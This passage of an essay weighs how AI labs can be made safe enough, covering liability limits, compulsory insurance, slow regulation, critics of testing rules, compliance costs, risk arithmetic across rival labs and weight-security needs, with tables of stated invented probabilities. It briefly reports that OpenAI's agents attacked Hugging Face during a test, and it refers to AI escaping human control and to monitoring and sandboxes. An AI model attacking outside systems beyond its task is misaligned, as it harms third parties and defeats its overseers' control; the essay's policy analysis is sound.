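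Hugging Face's experience gives this view some support, because the company detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But the same incident shows a weakness in relying on slow adoption, which can't protect the public from harm a model does before it is sold. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the model had any customers. The most dangerous uses of AI may be internal, and a product audit would come too late to catch them.

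Liability is limited in a different way, because a court can't take more from a company than it has, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is at most $1 billion. Fear of lawsuits would therefore justify only about a tenth of the safety spending that the expected harm would.

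Compulsory insurance would make labs pay for some of the risk in advance. The United States requires it for nuclear power plants, whose operators buy private cover and share a pool of roughly $16 billion for accidents. Their liability beyond that is limited, and inspectors still visit the reactors. AI insurers would have no record of comparable disasters to base prices on, and would probably want to inspect the labs too. Amodei calls for regulation in addition to liability in his November essay, and thezvi agrees that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

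Regulation could in principle supply much of what the labs lack, but it is slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and California didn't pass SB 53 until September 2025. That is 34 months for a fairly light transparency law. If AI progress has since doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, another 34 months would bring as much progress as more than five and a half years at the earlier pace. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

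Oversight also needs to be backed by penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's work at Anthropic and the supervision of banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, whereas METR can only publish.

The argument would look much stronger if a regulator stopped a lab from using a dangerous model internally, or if insurers charged careless labs enough to make them change their practices. There is no public record of anything like this happening. The June export-control directive against Fable 5 shows that the US government can suspend a released model quickly, but a lab can't plan its safety around an order it doesn't expect.

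### When caution makes things worse

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thinks the proposed rules would do harm. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling Amodei's plan for federal testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argues that models would wait in line for approval, China would overtake the United States, and the rules would end up serving the companies that asked for them. He doesn't deny that AI could escape human control, but he thinks Anthropic exaggerates how severe and how near the danger is.

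After Amodei's November essay, Freedom Bunker reported a related criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that only the largest labs can afford enough lawyers to deal with the rules, so those labs would end up writing them.

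Compliance costs are harder on smaller companies. Suppose the rules cost any frontier developer $50 million a year. Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, takes in that much in less than seven hours. A challenger with a $100 million budget would lose half of it. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models and by keeping the companies they regulate from drafting them. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

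In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Kahn (2026) replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Airlines, for example, gain from it because few people would fly if they thought crashes were common. But the comparison only partly answers Sacks, because an aircraft maker that waits a year for approval doesn't usually have to fear that a foreign rival will use the year to gain a decisive military advantage.

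How much of its lead an American lab would lose under the rules depends on how much of the research AI is doing. If a new model makes research 20 per cent faster, the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes would set the lab back about 15 days. A lab six months ahead of its Chinese rivals could do this for about 12 generations of models before it lost the lead. If AI did all the research, each wait would set the lab back the full 90 days, and the lead would be gone after two generations. Sacks's objection therefore gets stronger as the danger Amodei fears gets closer, unless China accepts the same rule. In November Amodei answered that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter control of chips, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

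So far Anthropic's caution hasn't ruined it. The company held Mythos back for months, and its share sale in November was still the largest on record. But its rivals kept launching models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, just as Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run. Outsiders can compare the labs' models again once Anthropic's January run produces one. If Anthropic has kept its place, the six-week delay will have done it little harm, but if it has fallen well behind and lost customers to less careful labs, the critics will have a real example.

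Caution about release can also reduce scrutiny. The same article relays claims from people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI that both labs have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. Customers and independent researchers find many faults in released models, but they can't look for them in a model that stays inside the company. This is a reason to apply the strict standards to internal use first and to let outside evaluators examine whatever the lab withholds, though it doesn't justify releasing a dangerous model.

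### Good enough and still defeated

Yudkowsky and MIRI came to doubt their own standard for the opposite reason. By 2022 he no longer expected any project to succeed, and MIRI has since put its hopes in a treaty. On this view, a lab could meet all six conditions and still fail, either because it ran out of time to solve alignment or because another lab built a misaligned AI first.

thezvi has a similar objection to Amodei. He calls Amodei's position "the operational excellence theory of alignment", meaning the belief that a well-run lab with a moderate amount of caution can make the risks acceptably small. He accepts that careless builders could make things much worse, and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of present systems. But he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and that the company encourages others to race while it tries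 to set them a good example.

Amodei himself doesn't rely on good operations alone. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four things he would do with the time gained from a slower pace: alignment, interpretability, testing and operational excellence, which covers such things as monitoring, sandboxes and training environments.

Rivals limit how much one lab can reduce the total risk. Suppose five labs each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If one lab becomes adequate and cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls only to 35 per cent. If all five do the same, it falls to about 5 per cent. This supports applying the standard to every lab, by law or by treaty, rather than abandoning it.

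The objection from technical difficulty is harder to answer. If present methods cannot align a superintelligence, no amount of security will change that. But the leaders of an adequate lab can recognise that they have failed and are willing to stop, and the lab's evidence might persuade others to stop too. An inadequate lab in the same position would probably go ahead. The conditions would then be useful mainly for preventing the lab from building the system.

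The weight this objection deserves depends on whether alignment methods keep working as models get stronger, and on what rivals do when a leading lab stops for a good reason and publishes that reason. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in 2026, but too briefly to show how rivals would respond, because competitors never had to decide whether to stop too.

### Whether all six conditions have to hold

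People sometimes argue for or against the standard as though a project needed to meet every condition. If each of the six holds independently with probability 0.7, all six hold with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. This figure changes a lot under other assumptions. The probabilities in the table below are all invented, and "success" means that the organisation doesn't spoil an alignment method that works.

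| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All six are necessary, and they are independent | 12% |
| Four are necessary, plus at least one of the other two | 22% |
| All six are necessary; each holds with probability 0.95 in half of labs and 0.45 in the rest | 37% |
| Each missing condition halves the chance of success | 38% |
| Any five are enough | 42% |
| Each missing condition halves the chance, and labs differ as in the third row | 50% |
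| All six are necessary, and they always hold or fail together | 70% |
| Any four are enough | 74% |

**Correlation** is likely, because leaders who understand the danger tend to hire people who do and to pay for security. In the third row the average probability of each condition is still 0.7, but the chance that all six hold is three times as high. Almost all of that comes from the serious labs, which each have a 74 per cent chance, compared with less than 1 per cent for a careless lab. The conditions can also conflict, since caution uses up a lab's lead and tight secrecy makes its leaders harder to check. If they conflicted badly enough, they might never all hold at once, so the chance could be below 12 per cent.

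One safeguard can sometimes substitute for another. A law that lets a regulator stop a training run could partly replace trustworthy command, and an agreement among rivals could replace a long lead. Anthropic's alignment procedure applies a similar idea to technical checks by auditing a model with many methods in parallel, so that one may catch what another misses. But these checks can't make up for managers who ignore the results, and excellent research can't make up for the theft of a model's weights.

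**Partial credit** puts Karnofsky's mosquito net analogy into numbers. If a project independently has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of six conditions, and each missing condition halves its chance of success, its expected chance of success is (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5)⁶, or 38 per cent. Using the same penalty for every condition is too simple, because a leaked idea may set a lab back two months, while a theft of the weights by a reckless government could be catastrophic. A lab should therefore be more willing to compromise on closure than on protecting its weights, and most willing to compromise on anything that an outside body can supply.

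The starting figure of 0.7 matters as much as any of this, and on the public evidence it looks generous for the labs of 2026. If each condition held independently with a probability of only 0.3, the chance of all six holding would be below 0.1 per cent. With the same penalty of one half for each failed condition, the chance of success would be about 8 per cent, so a lab that fails most of the conditions would still be unlikely to succeed under this more lenient rule.

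### How the difficulty of alignment changes the standard

If alignment takes little extra time, a lab hardly needs a lead and can often fix its mistakes before they matter. If it takes years, the lab has to protect its secrets, keep its resolve and hold its position in the race throughout. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matches plans to the time that politics might allow. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plans C and D are for a company acting alone.

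The requirement for protecting weights, for example, rises quickly. Suppose a project faces the same chance of theft every month and wants to keep the total chance below 5 per cent until the safety work is done.

| Time the safety work needs | Who could provide it | Highest acceptable chance of theft per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | A company with a short lead | 1 in 40 |
| 9 months | A company with a long lead | 1 in 175 |
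| 3 years | The US government | 1 in 700 |
| 10 years | Countries acting together | 1 in 2,300 |

A lab could perhaps reach the first row alone. Reaching the last two would take more time than any company had in 2026. If alignment is that hard, a standard for individual companies is the wrong approach, as MIRI now thinks.

Strict standards therefore do the most good if alignment is moderately hard. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that alignment is easy, 30 per cent that it is moderately hard and 20 per cent that it is very hard, and guesses how often a lab would succeed in each case.

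| Difficulty | Chance of this difficulty | Success with ordinary competence | Success with strict standards | Added to the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 97% | 1 point |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 80% | 15 points |
| Very hard | 20% | 2% | 7% | 1 point |

Strict standards raise the overall chance of success from about 57 to 74 per cent, and 15 of the 17 points come from the middle row. Anyone sure that alignment is easy, or that it is hopeless, can reasonably think the standards hardly matter. But Christiano wrote in 2022 that people mostly don't know how hard the problem is, and the mixed results of 2026 haven't settled the question.

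A lab could wait for better evidence before choosing its standard on some of the conditions, since a chief executive can give a safety officer a veto in an afternoon. But it can't wait that long to start on the strictest security, which RAND expected to take about five years to build.
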